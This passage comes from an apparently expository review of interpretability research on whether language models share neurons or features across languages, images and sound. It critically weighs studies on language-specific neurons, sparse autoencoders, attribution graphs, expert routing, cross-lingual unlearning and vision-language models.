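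‖output(x) − output without the neuron(x)‖ ≥ σ

To save computing time, they measured the change in the output of the neuron's own layer, not of the whole model.

Shared neurons are those related to all six languages, and neurons exclusive to French are those related to French but not to all six. Each group makes up roughly 0.3 per cent of a model's neurons. The word "exclusive" is misleading, because a neuron related to every language except Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the other five.

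Removing either the shared or the exclusive neurons badly damaged the models, while removing the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity. In older models, such as LLaMA-1 7B and the Qwen1.5 series, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons raised perplexity in all six languages, often by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones did. Newer models also had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons. Within a series of similar-sized models, the correlation between this ratio and multilingual test scores averaged 0.92. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons have developed into a "language-agnostic" core that supports abstract thought.

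The harm to every language is expected, because the shared neurons were chosen for being important in every language. The orders of magnitude are also less dramatic than they seem, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If removing the shared neurons raised the loss from 2 to 12 nats, and removing the exclusive ones raised it from 2 to 5, the first rise would be about three times the second in nats but more than 1,000 times the second in perplexity.

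The trend over time also has a simpler explanation. If a new model is better at Swahili, neurons that used to matter only for the other five languages may now matter for all six. They would move from the exclusive group to the shared one even if their function stayed the same. This shift would also produce a correlation with multilingual scores.

Chen and colleagues also trained only one group of neurons at a time on general text. Training the exclusive neurons helped most in the largest and smallest of three Llama models, while training the shared neurons helped most in the middle-sized one. The researchers had expected the exclusive neurons to help most in the largest model because its shared neurons should already be well trained. But the experiment included only one model of each size, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

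### Shared meaning or general machinery?

A model has to track the order of tokens and keep its hidden states within a range that later layers can process, whatever the text means. Removing the parts that do this would harm every language. Removing the very active neurons that Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their ablations would too.

Chen and colleagues describe no such step, and their criterion favours these neurons. Removing feed-forward neuron i takes away its activation times its value vector vᵢ at each token. Over a text of T tokens, the change in the layer's output is therefore

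impact = |vᵢ| × √(aᵢ(1)² + aᵢ(2)² + … + aᵢ(T)²)

where aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation on token t. A neuron with an enormous activation on the first token of every text could pass the threshold in all six languages without responding to meaning at all. Removing random neurons doesn't control for this, because most neurons have a much smaller impact.

A better comparison, which Chen and colleagues don't report, would use neurons that have equally large activations but matter in only some languages. They also don't report a control task that doesn't involve meaning, such as copying random letters.

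The most convincing control is to show that a part affects one kind of content in every language without affecting other content. Changing a neuron that only keeps hidden states stable might ruin a model's Thai and German, but it wouldn't turn singular nouns into plurals in both.

### Why sparse features may be better units

Neurons are hard to use for this test because many respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Ablating it could harm the model's handling of all four, and a researcher who tested only languages might label it a Korean neuron.

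A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to break such mixtures apart. It rebuilds a hidden state, or the output of a layer, from a long list of fixed directions:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + error

The sum resembles the one for neurons, but training forces nearly all of the f values to be zero on any given token. One autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 directions per layer and uses at most 32 of them at a time. Each direction is a sparse feature. Because so few are active at once, a feature is more likely than a neuron to represent a single concept.

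Sparse autoencoders, however, find only concepts that the model stores as directions, leave an error term that may contain something important, and produce features that depend on the text used to train them. Their advantage over neurons may also be modest, since Ye and colleagues found feed-forward neurons nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features.

### The same feature for grammar in many languages

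The idea of shared grammatical units is older than sparse autoencoders. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stanczak, Ponti and colleagues) covered 43 languages and found that classifiers trained on different languages relied on the same neurons for the same grammatical concepts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared English and Chinese and found evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages share.

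Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared sparse features in the middle layer of Llama-3 8B and Aya-23 8B, using 23 languages. For each language and concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept in the hidden states. They estimated which 32 features had the most influence on each classifier. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

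Next they removed features and measured how accurate the classifiers remained. In Llama-3, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered average accuracy to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. Removing the features that were influential in just one language had much less effect.

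That last comparison is somewhat biased against the single-language features. A few features have a large influence on each classifier and the rest have little, so a feature that makes the top 32 in many languages is probably near the top of each list, while one that makes it in only a single language may rank near the bottom. The autoencoders also learned mostly from English text, so they may have few features for the grammar of other languages, although Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct hidden states for those languages reasonably well.

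A larger problem is that the classifiers aren't part of the model. Removing a feature may stop a classifier from detecting plurals without affecting the model's own use of them. To test the features' effect on the model itself, the researchers had Llama-3 translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they fixed a single feature at a multiple of its highest normal activation. For several concepts, this often changed the translation, for instance from the present tense to the past. For others it often failed, and some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the model's output.

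When the intervention worked, it rarely changed any other grammatical concept, and general machinery can't explain that specificity. The lists of shared features are further evidence, because different concepts had on average only 13.9 per cent of their features in common. The overlap was highest between singular and masculine, at 40.6 per cent, as one would expect given that many languages express both with the same word ending or pronoun.

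Still, this evidence is only about grammar. A feature for the past tense is more abstract than a French verb ending, but it doesn't show that a model has one concept of a lemon for all its languages.

### Sparse features for a single language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* that language-specific neurons have counterparts among sparse features. They should not if such neurons were only an accident of neurons mixing several functions. The researchers adapted LAPE to the features of Llama 3.2 1B and used 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10 per cent of that language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its example texts, and less than half as active in every other language.

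Only 540 of about two million features passed. Most were in the middle and late layers, like the neurons that LAPE finds in the same model. Suppressing one language's features mainly raised perplexity in that language, and it affected other languages less than suppressing neurons did. Intervening on English features, however, had little effect. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that the model has many narrower features for English, few of which are active often enough to qualify.

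They also describe work by Deng and colleagues, who selected features by average activation instead of how often they were active. Ablating those features greatly increased the loss for the target language and left other languages largely unaffected. Ablating features chosen in either way therefore causes the same kind of selective damage as ablating neurons.

Some of the 540 features seem to encode knowledge about a country or culture. Andrylie and colleagues report a Thai feature for the word "Thailand" and Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. These descriptions are probably too narrow. To qualify, the Thai feature had to be active in nearly every Thai text, and most of those can't have been about Thailand. The descriptions are based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly, so the Thai one may leave out a weaker response to Thai text in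 general.

The same filter limits what the study can show about sharing. Features common to 9 to 15 of the languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, which Andrylie and colleagues see as support for a language-independent stage. But a feature active on more than a tenth of tokens is more likely to respond to punctuation or word position than to a particular meaning, and the filter would have excluded a feature for a specific concept such as lemons.

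### Following a computation through the layers

A sparse autoencoder describes what a hidden state contains. A transcoder imitates the feed-forward layers, so researchers can use its features to follow a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and the later ones. Researchers can estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, then use these estimates to draw an attribution graph, a map of the features that led to a particular answer.

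*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (November 2025) applied this method to small 12-layer GPT-2 models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the training text. The researchers computed the entropy of each feature's activity across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons. Every mixture produced the same pattern as the model trained without English, with the most multilingual features in the middle layers. Llama 3.2 1B had this pattern too, but a four-layer model did not, so a network may need a certain depth to develop separate stages.

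These averages can't rule out general machinery, because they weight each feature by how often it is active. A feature that responded to commas in five languages would make a layer look very multilingual. In the last layers, a few features are active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in their own language, so they could account for much of the drop in the average even if many of the other features served several languages.

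The attribution graphs are more informative because they include only features that influence a given answer. When the model completed a sentence about the four seasons, the graph had language-specific features at both ends and dense multilingual clusters in the middle. For determiners, words such as "the" and "a", the features were largely language-specific throughout. This is compatible with the shared gender feature that Brinkmann and colleagues reported. A model could represent "feminine" in the same way for French and German and still need separate features to choose "la" in one and "die" in the other.

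The graphs also suggest one function of language-specific parts near the input. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and features in the first few layers put them back together. Near the output, switching off the late features for one language and adding those for another made words in the second language much more likely, but the researchers usually had to adjust further features before the right word became the most likely.

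### One question in three languages

In a 2025 article for the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic used the same kind of graph to trace how a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered a question about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, which combined with features for the language of the prompt to produce the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the computations were similar but not identical.

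The researchers then exchanged parts of the computation:

- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the early features that tracked the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

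The features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts, yet they worked in French and Chinese. This is the best evidence in this area against the general-machinery explanation, because the interventions produced a different, correct answer. Intervening on parts that only keep the model running would have ruined the answer. The interventions are also relevant to whether the same components process meaning for every input, because the exchanged features helped compute the answer.

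However, the example covers only simple adjectives in three languages. For synonyms, the researchers had to make the new features six times as active as they were in the original prompt. One important step also happened through attention, which the method doesn't capture.

To see whether sharing was more general, Anthropic's researchers translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs to control for features that are active in almost any text. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which use different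 scripts. Some of the overlap could still come from numbers and names that stay the same in translation.

English still had a special role. The shared features for largeness had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on additional features for saying a particular word in that language. The researchers describe English as the default output. This would help explain why models with damaged language neurons so often give a sensible answer in English.

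### Which experts do different languages use?

The division of labour is easier to see in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so researchers can record which experts a sentence uses.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared the routing of English sentences with that of their translations into 12 languages. They averaged the router's weights over all the tokens in a sentence and measured how much the averages differed between each sentence and its translation. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, the difference was large in the early and late layers and small in the middle. Phi-3.5-MoE showed the same pattern except in its first two layers. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed it clearly only for languages it could partly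 handle, such as French and Chinese. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also reports that routing for English, Chinese and Arabic was most similar in the middle layers.

The better a model understood a language, the more similar the experts it used were to those it used for English. In the middle layers of OLMoE, the correlation between scores on the Belebele reading test and the difference in routing between a language and English was between −0.80 and −0.95. In GPT-OSS it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. For Bambara, which all the models handled very poorly, the routing stayed different from English throughout.

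Similar routing alone is weak evidence of shared meaning. Bandarkar and colleagues compared each sentence with its translation but not with unrelated sentences, and because each expert is a whole network, two languages could use different neurons within the same one. But they did compare routing for general English text with routing for English text about maths and medicine. The routing differed most in the middle layers, which suggests that the choice of experts there depends more on subject than on language. The texts also differed in format, which may have contributed to the difference.

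Their intervention is a better test. They identified middle-layer experts that were unusually active on maths or medical text in English, and made the router more likely to choose them when the model answered questions in other languages. Scores rose by 1 to 2 per cent across three models and more than 15 languages. In one case, accuracy on maths problems in Bengali rose from 77.6 to 82.4 per cent. Promoting experts in other layers, or experts that specialised in languages other than English, made the models worse. Experts selected for maths in English therefore help with maths in Bengali. The gains are small, but promoting parts that every text needs equally would probably not produce them.

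### Erasing facts from every language

The general-machinery objection would also fail if researchers could remove specific knowledge from all languages at once without harming anything else. Lizzo and Heck (2026) come close to this in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. They used invented facts about fictional authors, which a model can know only by being taught, and translated them into several languages. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet.

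One of their methods finds the directions in a model's weights that encode a set of facts, separates them from directions used for unrelated tasks, and removes them. The table shows the results when they used only the English facts. The score is a p-value, and they count a score above 0.1 as successful forgetting. Before the removal, every score was below 0.00000000001.

| Language of the questions | Llama 3 | Aya-23 |
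| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Chinese | | 0.046 |
| Chinese in Latin letters | | 0.153 |

Forgetting spread from English to Spanish and Italian, but it spread fully to Hindi and Chinese only when they were written in Latin letters. Lizzo and Heck infer that part of the knowledge is tied to a script. How well the models handle each script may also matter, since even before the removal both models did better on general tests in romanised Hindi than in ordinary Hindi. The removal also affected more than the targeted knowledge, as Llama 3's score for general ability in Spanish fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

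The researchers then separated the directions shared by all the languages from those specific to each one. Removing the shared directions made the model lose the facts in every language but keep most of its other abilities. Removing the directions specific to one language made it lose the facts in that language, with little or no loss in the others.

The first result is hard to attribute to general machinery, because other knowledge survived. But it concerns weights rather than neurons, and the model learned the facts in a short period of extra training. It may store such facts differently from those that appeared many times in ordinary text. The second result leaves open whether the Hindi-specific directions hold a Hindi copy of some of the facts or only connect Hindi words to a shared copy.

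## Do images and sound have neurons of their own?

Images and sound usually have neurons of their own by design. Most models that accept them combine a language model with a separate encoder, a network that turns a picture or a recording into vectors. The encoder handles only its own type of input, so it is a spoke in the semantic hub hypothesis even before it is connected to the language model. The hypothesis is about what happens next, inside the language model, where pictures, sounds and words all pass through the same layers.

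### How a picture gets into a language model

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. An image encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. An adapter converts these vectors to fit among the language model's own token vectors. The language model, or decoder, then processes the image tokens together with the words of the prompt. LLaVA's adapter is a very simple network, while InstructBLIP uses a larger one, the Q-Former, which picks out image features relevant to the question.

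Most of these decoders learned from text alone before they received any images. If images and words share neurons, training may have fitted the images into a space that already existed for words, and if they use separate neurons, the fit may be poor. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) gives an example of a poor fit. The researchers removed directions in the adapter's output that did not match the way text varies. When the encoder had not been trained to match text, this improved the decoder's loss, even though removing information should make predictions worse. When the encoder had been trained to match text, only 14 of 100 directions were specific to images, and removing them changed the loss by less than 1 per cent.

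Early-fusion models are a harder test. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that they train on every modality from the first step, with one loss over one shared vocabulary. Chameleon, the model in which Wu and colleagues used vectors made from English words to change the colours in a picture, turns each image into 1,024 tokens. Apart from the step that turns pixels into tokens, no part is designed only for images. But most studies of individual neurons use models with adapters.

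### Switching off neurons for images and sound

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) published the first search for modality-specific neurons in models of this kind. They studied Qwen2-VL, which accepts text, images and video, and Qwen2-Audio. For each prompt, they grouped the tokens by modality and gave every feed-forward neuron in the decoder a score for each group. The score could combine five measures: how often the neuron's activation was above zero, its average activation, its maximum activation, and two averages weighted by attention.

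Switching off the top 2 per cent of neurons lowered Qwen2-VL's average score from 0.56 to 0.24 and Qwen2-Audio's from 0.69 to 0.31. Switching off a random 2 per cent had no effect. These are the largest drops the researchers found. They chose Qwen2-VL's neurons using 15 combinations of datasets, and the choice with the least effect left its average at 0.51. The effect also depends on the scoring formula. In a comparison of 40 combinations of measures and selection rules, switching off random neurons left accuracy at about 0.90. Thirty-seven of the combinations left it between 0.80 and 0.90, and one lowered it to 0.17.

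The larger problem is that Huang and colleagues normally switched off the neurons for all modalities at once, including those for text. The table shows the effect on Qwen2-Audio. MMLU tests knowledge through written multiple-choice questions, LibriSpeech tests speech transcription, and VocalSound tests recognition of other sounds that people make.

| Neurons chosen from | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound |
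| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None off | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| All three datasets | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Neurons chosen from speech recordings mattered far more for answering written questions than for transcribing speech. The model's MMLU score fell below the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. The study therefore identifies neurons that the model needs, but not neurons that it needs for only one modality. Huang and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one modality at a time on a photo-captioning test, but this can't separate the modalities either, because captioning requires both a picture and words.

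Most of these neurons were in the early layers of the decoder, with a few in the last layers. This is roughly where spokes should be, although the early group may also include neurons needed for every input.

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) took up the narrower question of whether neurons specialise in particular kinds of image. They adapted LAPE to five kinds: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, views from a car, and aerial or satellite pictures. In the decoder of LLaVA-NeXT, they found 2,120 neurons for aerial pictures and 423 for documents. Switching the specialised neurons off made little difference to accuracy. The largest drop, from 42.5 to 38.5 per cent, was on questions about aerial pictures, with neurons in the encoder and adapter switched off as well. With only the decoder's neurons off, accuracy was 41.0 per cent. Accuracy on driving questions rose from 20.6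 to 24.2 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues similarly found no strongly selective neurons for academic subjects. A medical image and a street scene differ in content but reach the model through the same encoder and in the same format. If selective neurons form mainly where the input format differs, each of the five kinds of image should have few neurons that matter only to it.

### Losing sight without losing language

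Damaging the encoder produces a much clearer dissociation. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) switched off more and more of LLaVA-1.5's neurons while asking it to describe objects in photographs. They measured how well each description matched the picture and how fluent it was.

Researchers had to switch off 17 to 30 per cent of the neurons in the vision encoder before the model's descriptions matched the pictures no better than chance. Perplexity rose no more than about fourfold, so the model still wrote reasonable sentences, but about the wrong thing. This resembles word deafness. The result is almost inevitable, because text never goes through the vision encoder.

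Switching off five neurons in the decoder raised the model's perplexity from between 2 and 3 to more than 7,000 and destroyed its output on text-only prompts as well as on pictures. The same five neurons were responsible for all ten kinds of object. Three were in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of the 32-layer decoder. In InstructBLIP, the same effect required switching off between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object.

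Those five neurons probably belong to the general machinery that any text requires, because without them the model produces no meaningful text at all. They are also near the two ends of the network, not in the middle, so it would be a mistake to call them a semantic hub.

### One neuron for a picture and a word

Other researchers have looked for neurons that respond to the same concept in two modalities. The name *multimodal neurons* goes back to OpenAI's 2021 study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Some of CLIP's neurons responded to a concept both in photographs and in writing, but they were in its image network, where the writing was part of a picture.

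Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, found similar neurons in a decoder trained only on text. They connected it to an image encoder through a single linear layer and left the decoder's parameters unchanged. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to a caption, and multiplied the neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix to see which words it made more likely. Some neurons in the deeper layers responded to a particular visual concept and promoted the matching word, and removing these neurons changed the captions.

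Nobody had trained these neurons on images, so they must be text neurons that images can also activate. But a neuron that makes the word "horse" more likely may only help the model output that word. Images and text could share this output step under the hub hypothesis, but they could also share it if the model stored their meanings separately.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tests sharing between sound and text in more detail in Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. It uses recordings of animals and of people speaking, with a total of 24 labels for the animal, the speaker's emotion, the speaker's gender and the language spoken.

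For each label, they compared recordings with short written descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry." A neuron's score for "angry" in recordings was

average activation for angry voices − average activation for voices with the other emotions

and they calculated a second score in the same way from the descriptions. Subtracting the other emotions removes neurons that are active for any voice or any sentence. They then took the 100 or 200 neurons with the highest score in each modality. Neurons on both lists are what they call cross-modal concept neurons.

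The two lists overlapped far more than chance would predict, and more so when the labels matched. For instance, the list for the sound of a dog overlapped more with the list for sentences about dogs than with the list for sentences about cats. But the lists were far from identical. In one model, only about a fifth of the neurons on one list were also on the other.

Lin and colleagues argue that this kind of overlap is better evidence than the cosine similarity that Wu and colleagues used. They compared every audio label with every text label and calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from whether the labels matched. For cosine similarity, the share was under 10 per cent in all 12 combinations of model and task, and under 2 per cent in most. For neuron overlap, it ranged from 9 to 92 per cent. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found such a small gap between matching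 and mismatched pairs of sounds and labels. The comparison isn't a direct retest, because Lin and colleagues compared neuron activations from all layers together, whereas Wu and colleagues compared hidden states layer by layer.

### Does the model need these neurons, or can they only push it?

Steering shows that a neuron can influence an answer, but not that the model normally uses that neuron to answer. Lin and colleagues therefore ran both a steering experiment and an ablation.

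To steer a model towards "happy" while it listened to an angry voice, they changed the activation aᵢ of each cross-modal neuron for "happy" to

aᵢ + λ × (average for "happy" sentences − average for "angry" sentences)

where λ sets the strength. The change came entirely from text, so if it affected what the model reported about a recording, the neurons must have a similar role in both modalities. In 42 of 72 cases, one for each label in each model, it made the target answer significantly more common than changing random neurons did. Qwen2.5-Omni could even be made to report a happy speaker in every silent recording. Without steering it did so for 20 per cent of them, and with the best random set for 45 per cent.

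The ablation set growing numbers of cross-modal neurons to zero. It measured how many had to be zeroed before accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on the neurons' own task, and how many before it fell that much on the other three. The table gives both numbers, with the neurons' own task first.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
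| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, performance fell first on the task the neurons were linked to, often by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-Omni became worse at recognising emotion after losing 1,618 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of its total, and worse at the other tasks only after losing more than 70,000. The result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 is unreliable, since it appeared in only 39 per cent of repetitions with resampled test questions.

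The damage could also come from the answer options, since the questions were multiple choice and the options contained words such as "angry". A model without its neurons for "angry" might detect anger in the voice but fail to process the word in the option. Lin and colleagues ruled out this explanation for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni by switching off the neurons only at the audio token positions, which gave the same result. They don't report this check for the other combinations.

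DeSTA2.5-Audio fits the pattern less well. Steering worked for only seven of its 24 labels, and on two tasks the damage wasn't selective. This model also receives a written transcript of any speech, so it can identify the language without using the sound, though animal noises rarely produce a transcript. Its decoder kept the parameters it had learned from text, while the other two models' decoders were trained further on sound, which is perhaps why those models depend on shared neurons.

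The models evidently rely on some neurons that respond to the same attribute in sound and in text, but all the ablation tasks began with a recording. If the neurons for "angry" are part of a shared store, removing them should also make the model worse at answering questions about a written description of an angry person, but this has not been tested.

### Hearing French and reading French

Speech adds a complication because a model can receive French as audio or as text. Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, looked for two kinds of neuron: representation neurons, which respond to the language of the input, and control neurons, which help determine the language of the output. They count units in attention and other parts of the network as neurons, as well as feed-forward units.

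To find representation neurons, they had models translate German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese into English. The output was always in English, so differences in activation had to come from the input. They used Kojima and colleagues' average-precision method to choose 1,000 neurons per language, once for speech and once for text.

In SeamlessM4T, which has separate encoders for speech and text, only 5 to 7 per cent of the neurons chosen for one modality were also on any of the lists for the other. In Qwen2-Audio the figure was 45 to 47 per cent, and all the overlap was between speech and text in the same language. Random neurons from the same parts of the models overlapped by about 15 per cent, so SeamlessM4T shared fewer language neurons between speech and text than expected by chance.

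Nakai and colleagues suggest that the encoders explain the difference. Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder started from Whisper, a model trained to transcribe speech, so its output may already resemble text. SeamlessM4T's speech encoder had been trained on speech alone. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because it rests on two models that also differ in other ways. Either way, separate neurons for heard and written French don't imply that the model represents meaning separately for speech and text, since the task used to find them only required the neurons to distinguish languages.

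Researchers identified control neurons while SeamlessM4T was transcribing speech. They then fixed these neurons at values typical of another language, both during transcription and while the model was repeating written text. The table shows how much of the output was in the target language's script.

| Input → target | Transcribing speech | Repeating text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese → German | 95% | 77% |
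| Chinese → German | 96% | 59% |
| German → Chinese | 86% | 32% |
| French → Japanese | 87% | 26% |

Random neurons had almost no effect. Neurons found from speech could therefore change the language of a text task, though on average about half as strongly. Neurons selected at the first word of the output hardly worked, those selected at the sixth word worked fairly well, and those selected at the eleventh worked best.

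A change of script doesn't guarantee that the meaning survived, so Nakai and colleagues read 100 outputs from the German and Chinese experiments. Few words were unrelated to the original. But with the more effective neurons, half of the outputs from speech broke down into repetition, and the researchers excluded these when judging whether the meaning was intact.

Control neurons that work for both tasks behave like writer A in the toy networks, which could express content from either reader. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both tasks use the same decoder to produce written text.

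### The same task with different components

Nikankin and colleagues compared the parts of a model that solve a problem presented as a picture with the parts that solve the same problem presented in words. In the counting task, the model received either a picture of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana" and had to count the bananas. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

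They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that can do a task by themselves. A component was either a neuron or an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) at a particular position in the prompt. To test a circuit, they left its components alone and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a prompt with a different answer. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. These circuits contained, on average, 7 per cent of the components for text and 15 per cent for images.

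The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by their Jaccard similarity and corrected it for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

If two circuits overlapped by 20 per cent and random circuits of the same size overlapped by 10 per cent, the corrected overlap would be 11 per cent. The corrected overlap averaged 18 per cent across Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B.

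They also swapped parts between the circuits. For example, in the text circuit for counting, they replaced the components that handle the question with those from the image circuit.

| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | After exchanging the components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The picture, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 | No better than random components |
| The question | 12% | Almost as good as before |
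| The last position, where the answer appears | 38% | Almost as good as before |

The low overlap for the question is surprising, because its words were nearly the same in both versions. Yet the components that processed it in one version also worked in the other. Replacing one language's store with the other's in Network 2 would have failed, because neither store could process the other language. The result looks more like one shared system with spare capacity, in which either of two sets of components can process the question.

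This evidence has limits. The question and the answer are text in both versions, so their components never process image tokens directly. Exchanging them is still informative because they have to use what the model has extracted from the picture. For the picture itself, the researchers couldn't match positions in an image with positions in a text, so they had each exchanged component act at every position, which is rougher than the other two exchanges and more likely to fail. Even two differently worded text versions of a task might not reach a corrected overlap of 100 per cent, because that would require identical circuits.

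### Do pictures reach the shared space too late?

The three models did better on tasks in text than on tasks with the same content in images. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the models' representations of images become text-like too late. They compared the hidden states of image tokens with those of the equivalent text and found that the similarity rose slowly through the layers. By the time it was high, the models had already moved much of the information from the image to later positions in the prompt.

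To test this, they copied the image tokens' hidden states from a late layer back into an earlier layer in a second run. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap between images and text. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, but no model gained more than 2.4 points on facts about people and landmarks.

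The researchers report the best pair of layers for each case, and picking the best of many will exaggerate the benefit. Processing the picture twice also gave the model extra computation. As a control, they processed the text versions twice, and the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases, so the extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Early layers can apparently make good use of image content once later layers have brought it closer to text.

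Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) explain the same gap differently in *Process then Retrieve*. They argue that image tokens are already rich in meaning when they leave the encoder, so the decoder processes the text in its early layers and uses the image only near the end. Their main evidence comes from PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. They copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. The average was 34.23 when they copied the states of text tokens and 0.20 when they copied the states of image tokens.

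Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that the decoder barely changes its representation of the picture. But the divergence would also be small if the last layers no longer used the image tokens. Copying the same early states into the middle layers produced a larger divergence, 0.89. That suggests the model uses the picture mainly in its middle layers, which fits Nikankin and colleagues' account better than late retrieval does.

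Their attention measurements have a similar weakness. Each image token received much less attention than each text token in every layer, although the figure for image tokens rose a little near the end. But there were 1,024 image tokens, so at an average of 0.0005 each they would together receive about half of all the attention. When they switched off the 20 attention heads that attended most to the picture, the share of accurate captions fell from 83 to 66 per cent, while the share of correct answers to questions stayed at 68 per cent. The experiments used only 100 to 200 examples and don't establish that the decoder ignores pictures until the end.

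### A fact that changes for pictures but not for words

The most direct evidence for separate stores comes from editing facts. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a picture together with text to change a model's answer about a person or thing. When they asked about the same fact in text alone, the model often went back to its old answer.

To find out why, they asked for each fact in three ways: by name without a picture, with a picture but no name, and with both. They scored each neuron by how much it directly raised the score of the answer:

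contribution = aᵢ × (vᵢ · u)

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation, vᵢ is its value vector and u is the answer's vector in the unembedding. In InstructBLIP, the 1,000 neurons that contributed most when the question used only the name had an overlap of 0.022 with the top 1,000 when it used only the picture. The neurons for the picture alone and for the picture with the name had an overlap of about 0.93.

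Fu and colleagues infer that the model stores knowledge in a separate pathway for each modality. They then edited the text neurons and the image neurons separately, and the edits worked much better for both kinds of question, as one would expect if the model had two copies of the fact.

Their figures also fit another explanation. When the prompt contained both the name and the picture, the model could have looked up the fact by name, as it did without a picture, but it used almost entirely different neurons. So adding any picture, even an unrelated one, may change which neurons the model uses to answer. Asking about something by name alongside an unrelated photograph would test this. If the model still used the "image" neurons, they wouldn't be a store of facts about what it has seen.

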